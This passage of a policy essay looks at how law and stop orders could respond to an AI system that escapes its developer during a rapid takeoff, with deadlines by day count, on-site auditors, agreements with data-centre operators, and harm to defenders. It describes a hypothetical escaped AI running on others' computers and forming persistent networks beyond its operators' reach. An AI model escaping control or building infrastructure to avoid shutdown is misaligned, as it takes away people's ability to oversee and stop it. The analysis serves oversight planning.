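Law can still reach the people around an escaped AI system, even though it can't control the system itself. Officials could order cloud companies to shut down the computers it uses, banks to block its payments, and government agencies to disconnect infected networks. These orders would work best soon after an escape, while the system still depended on a few large data centres. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might form persistent networks outside their operators' infrastructure, and orders to identifiable companies would then achieve much less.

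The argument is therefore too absolute, but it is right that the deadline for orders to the developer comes before the end of the takeoff. If a system could escape on day 45, officials would have to detect the takeoff before day 29 to use a stop order under existing authority, and before day 13 if Congress had to pass a crisis statute first. An interim final rule would come too late even if they detected the takeoff on day 0. Nobody would know the date of the escape in advance, so officials couldn't calculate the risk of waiting for better evidence.

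### What speed can't fix

Officials can't use a fast order against research they don't know about. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies to keep their most advanced research systems for internal use. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants. Auditors could cut the detection delay from months to days if the company let them see the right systems and someone in government read their reports.

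The company might also refuse to comply. If the government needed ten extra days to get a court injunction and enforce it, it would be too late for a stop order from day 65 instead of day 75. Chan and colleagues propose agreeing procedures with data-centre operators for pausing particular research workloads, so that officials wouldn't need the developer's cooperation. This would help less with a company such as Google, which owns many of its own data centres.

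No American order can stop a developer in China from training a model on its own chips. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a foreign rival were also four months behind, a 45-day halt in the United States would use up more than a third of the lead. That would make it harder to decide on a halt, and the decision might take far longer than the 5 days in the example. An international agreement to slow down could ease the problem, but each side would need a way to check that the other was complying, and building one takes time.

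Stop orders can also harm defenders. The June suspension cut off the organisations that were using Mythos 5 to fix software flaws. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence in cybersecurity to speed up together, so taking AI away from defenders could leave them exposed to attackers who still have it. A halt to all automated research would also stop work on AI safety.

Officials can write exceptions for defenders and safety researchers, but they must then decide who qualifies and how to prevent cheating. This is closer to designing new duties than to telling a company to stop, and in the three-month example it would take up some of the time a simple order saves. After the June order, the Commerce Department took 14 days to restore access to Mythos 5 for a first list of organisations.
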